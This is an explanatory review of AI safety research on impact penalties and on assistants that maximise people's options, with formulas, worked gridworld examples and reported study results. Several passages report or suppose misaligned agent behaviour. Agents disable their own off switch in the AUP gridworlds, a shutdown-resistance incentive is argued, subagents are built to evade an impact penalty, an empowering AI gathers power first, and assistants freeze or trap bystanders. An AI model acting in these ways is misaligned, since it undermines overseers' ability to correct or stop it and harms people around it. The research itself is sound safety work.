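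Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, treat reward design as a repeated game. The designers write a reward, watch what the agent does, and correct their mistakes. Correction comes too late if the agent has already broken expensive equipment. Breaking equipment hinders many goals, so an agent that stays able to pursue many goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody has written it down yet.

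Most proposals subtract a penalty, called an impact measure, from the reward for the task:

total reward = task reward − λ × d(s, s′)

Here s is the state the agent has brought about, s′ is a baseline state to compare it with, d measures what has been lost or changed, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that has to make an omelette. A ban on irreversible actions would stop the agent from breaking the eggs, but a suitable penalty allows it because the reward for the omelette outweighs the loss of the eggs. The same penalty deters the agent from walking through a vase to save a few seconds, because the time saved doesn't outweigh the loss of the vase.

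### A box in a nine-square room

Suppose a box stands in the middle of a room three squares by three, and the agent can push the box but not pull it. The box can be on any of nine squares and the agent on any of the other eight, so there are 72 states, all reachable from the start. Once the box is against a wall, the agent can't get behind it to push it back but can still slide it into either of two corners, which leaves 24 reachable states. Once the box is in a corner, the agent can't move it again, and only 8 states are still reachable.

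The agent earns 1 point for clearing the middle square. If it pushes the box further, into a corner, it frees a little more floor and earns 1.1.

The simplest penalty, unreachability, depends on how hard it is to return to the baseline state, and is 1 if the agent can't return at all. Here the agent can't complete its task without an irreversible push, so it gets the full penalty whether or not it uses the corner, and the penalty gives it no reason to avoid the corner.

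Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead:

d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all |S| states x. R(s; x) is the reachability of x from s, which falls as the number of steps needed rises. If we ignore time, it is 1 when the agent can get there and 0 when it can't. The penalty is then the share of states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but no longer can:

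| Final place of the box | States still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Total reward with relative reachability, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 72 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Against a wall | 24 | 1 | 48/72 = 0.67 | 0.33 |
| In a corner | 8 | 1 | 64/72 = 0.89 | 0.21 |

The agent pushes the box against the wall and leaves it there.

Because of the "max" in the relative reachability formula, new options never make up for lost ones. They can under a penalty on lost empowerment, since, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, an agent that destroys one possibility and creates another could have as much empowerment as before.

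### Keeping other goals attainable

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method in *Conservative Agency*, looks at goals instead of states. The designers supply some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where R is the task reward, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could get by the standards of auxiliary goal i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. The division keeps the penalty on a similar scale from one situation to another.

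In the nine-square room, suppose each auxiliary goal gives every state a random value between 0 and 1, and the agent is patient. By the same calculation as for POWER, the best state it can settle in is worth 72/73 on average at the start, 24/25 with the box against a wall and 8/9 with the box in a corner. Before multiplying by λ, the AUP penalty is about 0.03 for the wall and 0.10 for the corner. The wall penalty is thus about a quarter of the corner penalty, compared with three-quarters under relative reachability. AUP's ratio is lower because the 24 states still reachable with the box against a wall include a good one under most auxiliary goals.

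Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to pursue other goals. The penalty on gains matters when the agent has an off switch. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, disabling the switch leaves the agent better able to pursue almost every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. However, AUP also discourages gains that people would welcome.

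### Compared with what?

Each common choice of baseline state has a characteristic fault.

| Baseline | Fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | The agent blocks changes that other people make | It takes sushi off a conveyor belt before a diner can eat it |
| The state that would exist if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own useful work | It earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, then puts it back to break |
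| The state that would exist if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent misses delayed effects | It leaves a door open, and the wind knocks over a vase |

The stepwise baseline compares the outcome of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only that action. It penalises each action only once, which stops the agent from undoing its work. But it can miss delayed effects. When an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact a moment later, and from then on it will break whatever the agent does, so the agent is never penalised for breaking it. Designers can fix this by simulating the future both with and without the latest action.

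A harder case is an agent that has to open the front door on its way to a shop, when the simulation predicts that the wind will then break a vase inside. The agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, a broken vase is the default outcome, so it has no reason to go back and close the door.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, use this example to argue for comparing the agent with one that has never acted. Closing the door is good because it undoes something the agent did only as a means, but putting the vase back on the belt undoes the purpose of the task. They suggest rewarding the agent for every moment the vase stays safe, so that it doesn't put the vase back. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to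 Avoid Negative Side Effects*, reply that this gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown, since it keeps receiving reward after the job is done. They also note that many tasks have no clear point of completion, and consider the problem unsolved.

Doing nothing isn't always safe, either. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. If its side effects are measured against that crash, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats.

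### Rewarding future tasks

The 2020 paper also derives a penalty from a simple assumption, which is that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else later. When the current task ends, the agent receives a bonus for how well it could do on an unknown next task:

bonus = λ × Σ F(i) × E[ γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′)) ]

Task i is to reach a particular state, F(i) is the probability of that task, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the task would take from s. As in the formula for POWER, γ makes later rewards count for less. The baseline state s′ is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start.

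Without the baseline, the agent would take the diner's sushi, because some future tasks involve sushi. The "max" prevents this because Nᵢ(s′) is infinite if the diner would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent earns nothing for saving it. In a deterministic world, the agent can never raise its bonus above what it would get for doing nothing, because max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′)) is never smaller than Nᵢ(s′). The method then gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability.

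This is harder when events depend on chance. If a visitor knocks over a vase one time in ten, the agent shouldn't interfere on those occasions, but it shouldn't break the vase itself on the other nine either. It would need to know whether the visitor was going to knock over the vase this time, and Krakovna and colleagues don't see how to arrange that outside a simulation.

### Gridworlds and SafeLife

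The early tests used gridworlds, simple environments made of squares. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues compared several penalties and baselines on the sushi belt, the vase belt and a room with a box. In the box room, the agent could reach its goal fastest by pushing the box into a corner, or slightly more slowly by pushing it aside. With unreachability as the penalty, it pushed the box into the corner under every baseline. With relative reachability or attainable utility, it almost always pushed the box aside.

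*Conservative Agency* tested agents in five gridworlds, where they could trap a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable their own off switch, rescue a vase and then put it back in danger, or block a pallet on its way to someone. AUP avoided all five faults. Relative reachability, with the never-acted baseline and a penalty only on losses, disabled the switch and put the vase back. A version of AUP that penalised only losses also disabled the switch. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass every test if it used their baseline and penalised gains as well as losses, so the results are stronger evidence about those two choices than about whether to count states or goals. AUP needed only five random auxiliary goals to avoid trapping the crate.

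In the 2020 tests of future tasks, an exact version of the method caused no side effects and did not interfere with the sushi, but it ran out of memory in a room with three boxes. In that room, a neural-network approximation averaged 1.04 side effects per attempt, compared with 3 for an agent without the bonus.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied AUP to SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent earned points for building or removing certain patterns. The researchers also scored how much it disturbed fragile green patterns, but the agent did not see this score. The single auxiliary goal came from a network trained to compress the agent's view of the game into one number. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without the penalty.

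| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

These are good results for such an uninformative goal, though they vary a lot between tasks. An agent given a cruder penalty for every changed cell caused fewer side effects in two of the tasks but earned less reward. The researchers couldn't explain why four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one.

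Recent tests with language models mostly measure side effects without using these penalties. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash a version of the box gridworld. When the models received only their reward, they usually pushed the box into the corner to gain two points. When they also received a bare warning after each dangerous step and could write rules for themselves between rounds, Gemini learned the safe route in all three trials and Claude in two. The instructions never mentioned that the box mattered, so the failures are weak evidence about realistic tasks. The warnings also came from a program with access to the hidden score, whereas option preservation is supposed to work when nobody has identified the harm.

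*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2 per cent of runs, the model made a change the user hadn't authorised, such as commenting on an internal ticket when asked only to answer a customer. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, and the model should have asked a question first. Where the request was clear, 4.1 per cent of successful runs included an unauthorised change. The benchmark doesn't check whether anyone can reverse the changes. *Planarian* (2026) argues that people need to be able to roll back an agent's changes to files and databases. Rollback can restore a deleted file, but it can't undo the effects of an email that somebody has already read.

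### How heavy should the penalty be?

A heavy enough penalty stops an agent from doing anything useful. In the AUP gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, which made every auxiliary goal unattainable. The penalty for reaching it was therefore exactly λ, leaving a net reward of 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, this was negative, so the agent never finished. In SafeLife, an agent with a large λ stopped moving.

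Turner and colleagues propose starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This works in the nine-square room, where the agent leaves the box alone if λ is above 1.5, pushes it against the wall if λ is between 0.45 and 1.5, and pushes it into the corner if λ is below 0.45. But if the corner earned 1.4 points instead of 1.1, no value of λ would give the right behaviour. As λ fell, the agent would go straight from doing nothing to pushing the box into the corner. Lowering λ is therefore safe only if the first useful thing the agent does is also harmless, which someone has to check.

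Lindner and colleagues expect the problem to get worse in the real world, where small disturbances spread. If walking around changes next month's weather, an agent that can predict this will find that everything it does has a large impact. It will either stay still or, if λ is low enough for it to act, tolerate real damage. Describing the world more coarsely helps somewhat, but the designers still have to separate harmful changes from neutral and good ones, which the penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

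*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP to language-model agents and adjusts λ automatically, raising it after a bad outcome and lowering it after good ones. This approach suits mistakes people can survive and learn from, but is unsuited to a single irreversible disaster.

### Helpers that evade the penalty

Stuart Armstrong had worried that satisficers might build helpers, and in 2020 his *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* raised a similar objection to impact measures. Suppose the factory agent builds a robot that makes clips by any means available, and then does nothing forever. The agent may incur a penalty once, for building the robot. After that, the stepwise baseline compares the agent's behaviour with doing nothing, which is what the agent is already doing, so the penalty is zero whatever the robot does.

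The never-acted baseline is harder to get round with a helper. A helper can't get round a penalty for losing abilities, because the abilities are still gone, but it can often get round a penalty for gaining them by becoming powerful on the agent's behalf while keeping the agent itself weak. This is a problem for AUP, which relies on the stepwise baseline to stop the agent undoing its work and on the penalty for gains to protect the off switch.

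Designers could count a helper's abilities as the agent's own, but they would need a way to recognise helpers. If they counted everyone's abilities as a precaution, the agent would have a reason to stop people from becoming more capable. None of the gridworlds or SafeLife tasks let the agent build another agent, so the experiments don't test this objection.

### Whose options does the penalty protect?

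Relative reachability does not penalise a factory agent for locking the owner out of the wire store, because the agent can still reach every state it could reach before. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this criticism of AUP and future tasks, because the futures they protect are "the agent's own options".

Defenders can reply that the agent's abilities are what people need to protect if they are going to correct its goal and set it to work again. The owner can tell a corrected agent to unlock the store. This reply is reasonable as long as she can still correct the agent, which AUP's penalty on gains is meant to ensure. *Low impact agency* (2023) goes further, saying that such an agent has an incentive not to amass power. But Turner (2022) acknowledges that he has no method that reliably prevents power-seeking in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*,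 the thesis in which he collected his work on AUP.

The reply also doesn't protect bystanders, who may have no say in the agent's next goal. If the agent fences off a path that it can still use, it keeps its own options but forces a neighbour to walk round. *Be Considerate* (2021) proposes adding a term to the agent's reward for how well others around it can expect to do in future. This gives the agent a reason to leave the path open if its designers included the neighbour in that term and have some idea of where she might want to go.

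## Can an agent help people by maximising their options?

An owner-directed option maximiser tries to give a person more options rather than just preserve the ones they have, and its designers don't have to know what that person wants. If the owner of the paperclip factory might want clips, nails or hooks next month, unlocking the wire store, repairing the machine and buying more wire will all probably help her.

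This reasoning applies instrumental convergence to helping people. People's goals vary too, so an assistant that gives people more options will usually help them, even if it never learns what their goals are.

An agent could instead infer a person's goal from her behaviour and help her achieve it. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that controls four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot guesses B and opens only that. A robot that considered her options would open both B and C. It would ignore door A, which is too small for her, and door D, which leads to the same place as C.

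### Early experiments

Du and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where four heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but didn't know which square the person was heading for. It estimated her empowerment by sampling 1,000 possible futures and taking the logarithm of the number of different states they ended in.

| Assistant's method | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
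|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal, treating every square as a candidate | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increases the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the square the person wanted. She then waited beside it. The assistant learned nothing new from this, so neither moved again. An assistant that increased her empowerment avoided this problem, but took nearly twice as many steps as one that inferred her goal from a short, correct list of possible goals.

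In another study, the researchers had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. A software copilot could override the player's controls. It earned a reward for landing at the site, which it couldn't see, and in one version it also earned a small bonus for keeping the craft controllable. To calculate the bonus, the researchers simulated ten random flights from the craft's current position and measured how widely their end points varied. The bonus raised the success rate from 17 per cent to 33 per cent. Players also reported feeling more in control, but this difference wasn't statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of questions they asked.

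When the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a craft in the air can still go to many places that it can't reach once it has landed.

Calculating empowerment properly requires a simulator and a list of everything the person could do. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, proposed three measures that an assistant can learn by watching another agent. One counts the states that agent might be in after n steps. Another is the entropy of that future state, which also reflects how likely each possibility is. The simplest is the entropy of the other agent's next action.

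In one test, the assistant learned to stand on a switch that held a door open so that the other agent could reach an apple. In another, the apple lay at the end of a corridor. An assistant that looked far enough ahead kept out of the way, but one that looked less far ahead blocked the corridor's entrance, because an agent has few ways to move inside one. In a game of tag, three assistants trained to increase the other agent's choice protected it better than assistants trained directly on its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that they had more to learn from, because the other agent's choice changes at every step, while it is caught only occasionally.

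### Is empowering people nearly enough?

In 2022 Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, made the much stronger claim that empowering humanity is almost enough to make an AI system safe, even without a detailed model of human values. He argued that whatever people want in the distant future, they will need things like knowledge, health and wealth to get it. The further ahead one plans, the more the best plans for different goals resemble one another. He also argued that any very capable AI will have to learn a model of the world that includes itself and people, so its designers would only need to make it maximise people's power instead of its own.

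Cannell accepted that an AI that wanted to empower people would probably begin by gathering power for itself, so that it could help more later. A selfish AI would do the same, and people would struggle to tell the two apart by the AIs' words or actions. He suggested testing such systems in sealed simulations and examining their internal workings.

The argument relies on instrumental convergence being strong enough to determine what the AI should do. Tarsney's proof that no single ranking of power suits every distribution of goals is a problem for this assumption, because it applies to people's goals as well as machines'. Someone who mainly wants to avoid one disaster needs a different kind of power from someone pursuing one rare success.

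### Options that people want to spend

People want more than options. If the factory's owner wants a paperclip today, an assistant that cares only about her future options would prefer her to leave the wire alone. One critic of Cannell's proposal argued that the assistant would also prefer her not to want the clip. The critic imagined a system of contracts that coordinates people better than trust and friendship do. With such a system in place, an AI that maximised human power might remove the desire for friendship, even though people value friendship for its own sake.

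Cannell replied that he had called empowerment only "almost" enough because it covers the long-term part of what people want. The AI could learn their short-term wants directly, which he thought would be much easier. He also argued that a cautious definition of "humanity" would stop the AI from changing people too much, and that the AI could have a deadline. If its goal were to make people as powerful as possible in 2048, the goal wouldn't depend on how they used that power in 2049.

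The critic agreed that a deadline would solve this problem. But until the deadline, the AI would still have a reason to discourage people from using up their options, so the proposal would depend heavily on the learned model of short-term wants. The critic also suspected that an AI with a good enough model of what people value wouldn't need empowerment as a separate goal, because it could work out when more options would help them. This seems right, and it weakens the proposal's main attraction, which was that designers could avoid specifying human values in detail.

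Another critic cited the hovering copilot as evidence that people sometimes want to commit themselves. Tourists who board a submarine and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree deliberately give up options. Cannell answered that much of this is exchange rather than loss, since the tourist spends money but gains a story to tell. He blamed the hovering on the game's short time horizon. If the craft had limited fuel and the pilot could live for years after landing, landing would preserve more options than staying in the air.

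That explains the lander, but someone still has to choose the horizon. The critic noted that an assistant with too short a horizon is short-sighted, while one with too long a horizon never lets its owner spend her money. The hardest case in the exchange was a person who wants to die. Cannell argued that people who feel this way usually want their suffering to end and would accept relief if they could get it, so an AI that tried to keep them alive would serve their deeper wishes. A commenter replied that several countries allow euthanasia and that it can be the right choice. Cannell's answer doesn't cover a patient whose suffering nobody can relieve.

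### Mistakes and meaningless control

More options can also mean more ways to go wrong, which is why people put fences at the top of stairs, restrict dangerous drugs and design electrical sockets so that nobody can touch a live wire. Cannell replied that these precautions protect options overall, because death, injury and addiction remove far more options than a fence does. A toddler may not understand the fence, but the AI would work out her options using its own knowledge of stairs, not hers.

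Maximising a person's options is a good way to help a toddler. With adults, this approach would let an AI stop a climber from attempting a dangerous mountain because she would have more options if she stayed at home.

Another objection is that empowerment counts control a person can't use. Suppose an AI puts a person in front of a machine that scrambles whatever she types and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. She has enormous control according to the formula for empowerment, because each message leads to a different future. But she doesn't know which message leads to which future, so she can't bring about anything she wants. Similarly, the formula gives the factory's owner 10 bits of control whether or not the ten switches are labelled.

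Cannell discussed a related problem. In principle, anybody could type the secret key to someone else's cryptocurrency, but they can't take the money in practice because they don't know the key. He thought a realistic measure should count only the outcomes an agent could work out how to reach. This would also deal with the scrambling machine, but the AI would need a good model of what each person knows and can figure out.

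### Counting what people actually do

In 2024 Vivek Myers and others proposed a measure called effective empowerment. It measures how much the actions a person tends to take affect the future, whereas the original version of empowerment measures how much she could affect it by using her possible actions in the most informative way. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes effective empowerment as reflecting how efficiently an agent can move through the possible states. A neural network can learn to estimate it from examples, which makes it practical in larger worlds, although Myers and his colleagues still tested it in settings like gridworlds and video games.

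Measures based on actual behaviour can give a score of zero to someone who knows exactly what she wants. Effective empowerment can't exceed the entropy of her next action, which is 2 bits if she wanders in four directions at random and zero if she always walks straight to the apple. An assistant that maximised such a score would have some reason to keep her undecided.

### Empower: stopping at the next decision

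In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied effective empowerment to a language model that suggests code while a programmer types. Such assistants often begin well, then guess wrongly what the programmer intends and keep writing, so she accepts a long block of code and has to repair part of it. The researchers' method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the predictable parts and stop where she has a real choice to make.

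The training data consist of finished programs. The method works as follows:

1. Cut a program at a random point. Everything before the cut is the text so far.
2. Ask a language model how probable the program's actual continuation is, token by token. (A token is a short piece of text.)
3. Keep the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a limit.
4. Train the assistant to produce that continuation and then stop.

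If x is the text so far, y₁ to yᵢ are the next i tokens and p is the language model's estimate, the rule picks the largest i for which

−log₂ p(y₁ … yᵢ | x) < η

This is the same as requiring the total probability to be more than 2^(−η). The designers choose the threshold η, which sets how far the assistant may go.

Suppose the factory's owner is writing a program to find boxes with fewer than nine clips, and the cut comes after `for i in`. The language model might give these probabilities for what she wrote next:

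| Next piece of the program | Its probability | Total probability so far | −log₂ of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| `range` | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| `(n` | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| `):` | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| New line and indent | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| `if` | 0.30 | 0.26 | 1.94 |
| `clips` | 0.40 | 0.10 | 3.27 |
| `[i]` | 0.90 | 0.09 | 3.42 |
| `< 9` | 0.10 | 0.01 | 6.74 |

With η = 0.32, the total probability must stay above 80 per cent. The assistant learns to finish the first line, start a new one and then leave her to decide what the loop should do. With η = 4, the minimum is about 6 per cent, so the assistant also learns to write `if clips[i]` and leaves only the comparison to her.

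The link to empowerment is an inequality. The effective empowerment of her next token a, given the text so far x and the future text f, is

I(a; f | x) = H(a | x) − H(a | f, x) ≤ H(a | x)

where I is mutual information and H is entropy. If her next token is easy to predict, H(a | x) is small, and so is the influence she has by typing it. The assistant may as well type it for her. Since nobody knows H(a | x) exactly, Ellis and colleagues estimate it from the single token she did write, as −log₂ p(a | x).

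This rule is a rough guide to which decisions matter. Whether she calls a variable `i` or `k` may be hard to predict but make no difference to what the program does. Predictable choices can also be important. If most programmers would write `<` where she needs `<=`, the assistant may fill in `<` and introduce a bug. The rule identifies decisions that are uncertain for programmers in general, so it should work less well for somebody with unusual aims.

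### Results with simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues trained three small language models on another language model's solutions to 4,138 programming questions, so the method needed no human feedback. They then tested each assistant with a larger model playing the programmer. In each round, the simulated programmer accepted or rejected a suggestion and then added up to ten tokens of its own. The table shows how many of 554 competition problems the pairs solved. One baseline is the same assistant model trained to write the next 20 tokens, however predictable they are.

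| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | Empower | Trained on 20 tokens | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 17.4% |

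Empower did best in every row, although its lead over the best baseline in the fifth is small enough to be due to chance. The abstract's average gain of 192 per cent over a fine-tuned baseline doesn't match the detailed results. Against the 20-token baseline, the average gain is about 117 per cent with Gemma as the programmer and 98 per cent with Llama, and only the fourth row shows a gain close to 192 per cent.

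That baseline is also weak. With Llama as the programmer, all three assistants did worse after the 20-token training than with no training. The comparison doesn't include a programmer working alone, so we can't tell how much any of the assistants helped.

Short suggestions are easier to accept, which might explain part of Empower's success. But where Empower ends a suggestion also seems to matter. When Llama was the programmer, it accepted suggestions from untrained models limited to ten tokens more often than it accepted Empower's, yet it solved fewer problems with them.

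### Results with 18 people

In the human study, 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems, first without help and then with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant used Empower, with η = 4. The other was the same model without the training, limited to 20 tokens.

| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
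| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Empower made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 31 per cent higher rate. People preferred it by 14 to 4, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.015), but the difference in relevance could easily be due to chance.

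People accepted a larger share of Empower's suggestions, but fewer in total. Multiplying the figures gives about 17 accepted suggestions per person with Empower and 21 with the untrained model. The number they had to ignore fell more, from about 312 with the untrained model to 191 with Empower. People seem to have liked an assistant that interrupted them less. Ellis and colleagues measured preferences and keystrokes, and didn't report whether participants solved the problems faster or more often.

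### From suggesting code to acting in the world

These results are encouraging for a method that needs no human feedback, but they provide little evidence about how a powerful agent that maximises people's options would behave. Empower uses empowerment to select training examples, which the assistant learns to imitate. The assistant doesn't plan ahead or receive any reward for keeping the programmer's options open. An agent that did might behave like the hovering copilot and discourage her from finishing, because a finished program leaves her nothing more to write. In the experiments, the programmer could stop whenever she liked, and the assistant had no reason or way to prevent it.

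Ellis and colleagues expect the approach to extend to agents that notice when a person would predictably take some action and take it for her. The threshold for acting would then need to reflect how much harm a mistake would do, as well as how likely the person is to take the action. If there is a 95 per cent chance that the factory's owner would delete a file, an assistant that deletes it for her will usually save her a click, but one time in 20 it will destroy something she wanted. A wrong suggestion in a code editor wastes only the time she takes to ignore it.

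They also acknowledge that somebody could train an assistant to empower itself, but say that their methods avoid this risk by focusing on collaboration with people. That argument is reasonable for a program that completes lines of code, but less reassuring for an agent that can make long-term plans. Cannell expected even an AI devoted to empowering people to start by acquiring power of its own.

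## How can maximising people's options harm them?

An assistant that aims to give a factory's owner more options might buy all the wire in the district. This would leave the owner's neighbour with fewer options, and the neighbour is a bystander whose options aren't part of the assistant's goal.

### What a bystander can lose

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Claire Yang and colleagues call this bystander disempowerment. They measure power by effective empowerment over the next few steps. If e(sₜ) is the bystander's effective empowerment at step t, her total under an assistant with policy π is

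J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ e(sₜ) ]

where γ makes later steps count for less. The assistant disempowers her if J(π) is lower than J(π₀), her total under a reference policy π₀. In the experiments, the reference is an assistant that acts at random.

This measure can detect a loss that counting reachable places would miss. If the assistant drove the neighbour round the district on a route it chose, she would still visit every street, but nothing she did would affect where she went.

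Their theorem concerns "trade-off" actions, which raise the user's long-run empowerment and lower the bystander's by at least δ. Let η be how much more often the trained assistant takes these actions than the reference assistant does, added up over time with the same weights. Let ε be the most the bystander could gain from all other differences between the two assistants. If ηδ > ε, the assistant disempowers her. For example, four extra trade-offs that each lower her empowerment by half a bit take away 2 bits, which outweighs a gain of 1.5 bits from the other differences.

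This adds little, since anyone who knows all three numbers already knows that her losses exceed her gains. But it does show that the harm depends on how often the assistant helps one person at another's expense, which it has chances to do in nearly every shared space.

### Tests in a small grid

Yang and colleagues tested this in five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walk to a goal square, earn a point and get a new goal elsewhere. An assistant learns to serve the user, either by maximising her empowerment over the next three steps or by inferring her goal and helping her reach it. The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The table shows the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

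| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push the boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull the boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives don't differ significantly in the first two rows, but they do in the last two. A more capable assistant therefore isn't always worse for bystanders. An assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user, including some that leave the bystander no worse off.

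In some of the worst layouts, the assistants harmed the bystander in different ways. One that could only push boxes stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another built a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it. A third left the bystander shut in the corner where she started, because the user's goal never appeared there and freeing her would not have helped the user.

In the last row, the goal-inferring assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when she tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treats her movements as noise that gets in the user's way. The other assistant already assumes that the bystander moves at random when it calculates the user's options, so it has less to gain from stopping her.

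They didn't test this explanation, and the choice of reference may account for part of the gap. A random assistant that can freeze people will sometimes freeze the bystander, so an assistant that rarely does so compares well. This makes the 96 per cent more striking and the 27 per cent less reassuring. The empowerment estimates also assume that everyone else acts at random for the next three steps, so they reflect where the boxes are better than what the assistant is about to do.

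### Adding the bystander to the goal

One possible remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's empowerment and the bystander's. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 further layouts, in which people had to fetch a key before entering their goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. It also increased the bystander's reward but reduced the user's.

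Somebody therefore has to decide how much of the owner's convenience to give up, and people may not want to buy an assistant that also works for their neighbours. Simply adding up people's bits also permits very unequal outcomes. Suppose the owner and her neighbour have 3 bits each, which is eight options. A change that leaves the owner with 6 bits and the neighbour with 1, which is only two options, still raises the sum from 6 to 7.

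### Power as the ability to attain goals

Jobst Heitzig, who also worked on the SatisfIA agents, and Ram Potham have designed an objective that counts everybody and resists trades like this. They presented it with simulations in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) and revised the theory in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026). The robot builds up its objective in stages:

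1. For each goal g that a person might have, it estimates C(g), the probability that she would attain g if she pursued it. Later success counts for less.
2. It combines these into her individual power in bits, I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ. The exponent ζ must be above 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2.
3. It combines everyone's power into a total, P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), where ξ sets how strongly the robot dislikes inequality.
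4. It combines the totals for all future moments into a long-term figure, which it marks down for uneven power over time and for uncertainty.

The robot needs a model of how a person would behave if she had a given goal, including what she knows and what mistakes she makes, but it never guesses which goal she has.

The exponent ζ gives more weight to outcomes a person can reliably bring about. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results between them, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

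Modelling what people know also accounts for control they can't use. For example, the owner's ten unlabelled switches give her 10 bits of ordinary empowerment. If only the 1,024 final settings count as goals, she gets the one she wants one time in 1,024, so her power is log₂(1,024 × 1/1,024²) = −10 bits. Labelling the switches would raise it to 10 bits.

The third stage protects the neighbour. With ξ = 1, P is 2 when two people have 3 bits each, but 0.96 when one has 6 bits and the other has 1. The robot therefore rejects the change from the equal split to the unequal one, even though it increases the plain sum.

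### Protecting a person's last choice

Heitzig and Potham pay particular attention to a person's last bit, the difference between having two options and having one. Suppose that she and k other people have 1 bit each. They proved that if

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

then no gain to the others, however large, can make up for taking her last bit.

With ξ = 1, this protects her against only one other person. Three people with 1 bit each contribute ½ + ½ + ½ = 1.5 to the sum inside P. If the robot takes away one person's last choice, leaving them with 0 bits, and gives the other two 3 bits each, the sum becomes 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25. A smaller sum means a higher P, so the robot approves. The result also doesn't cover cases in which somebody else already has no choice. With ξ = 1, the robot would reduce one person from two options to one if this raised another person from one option to four.

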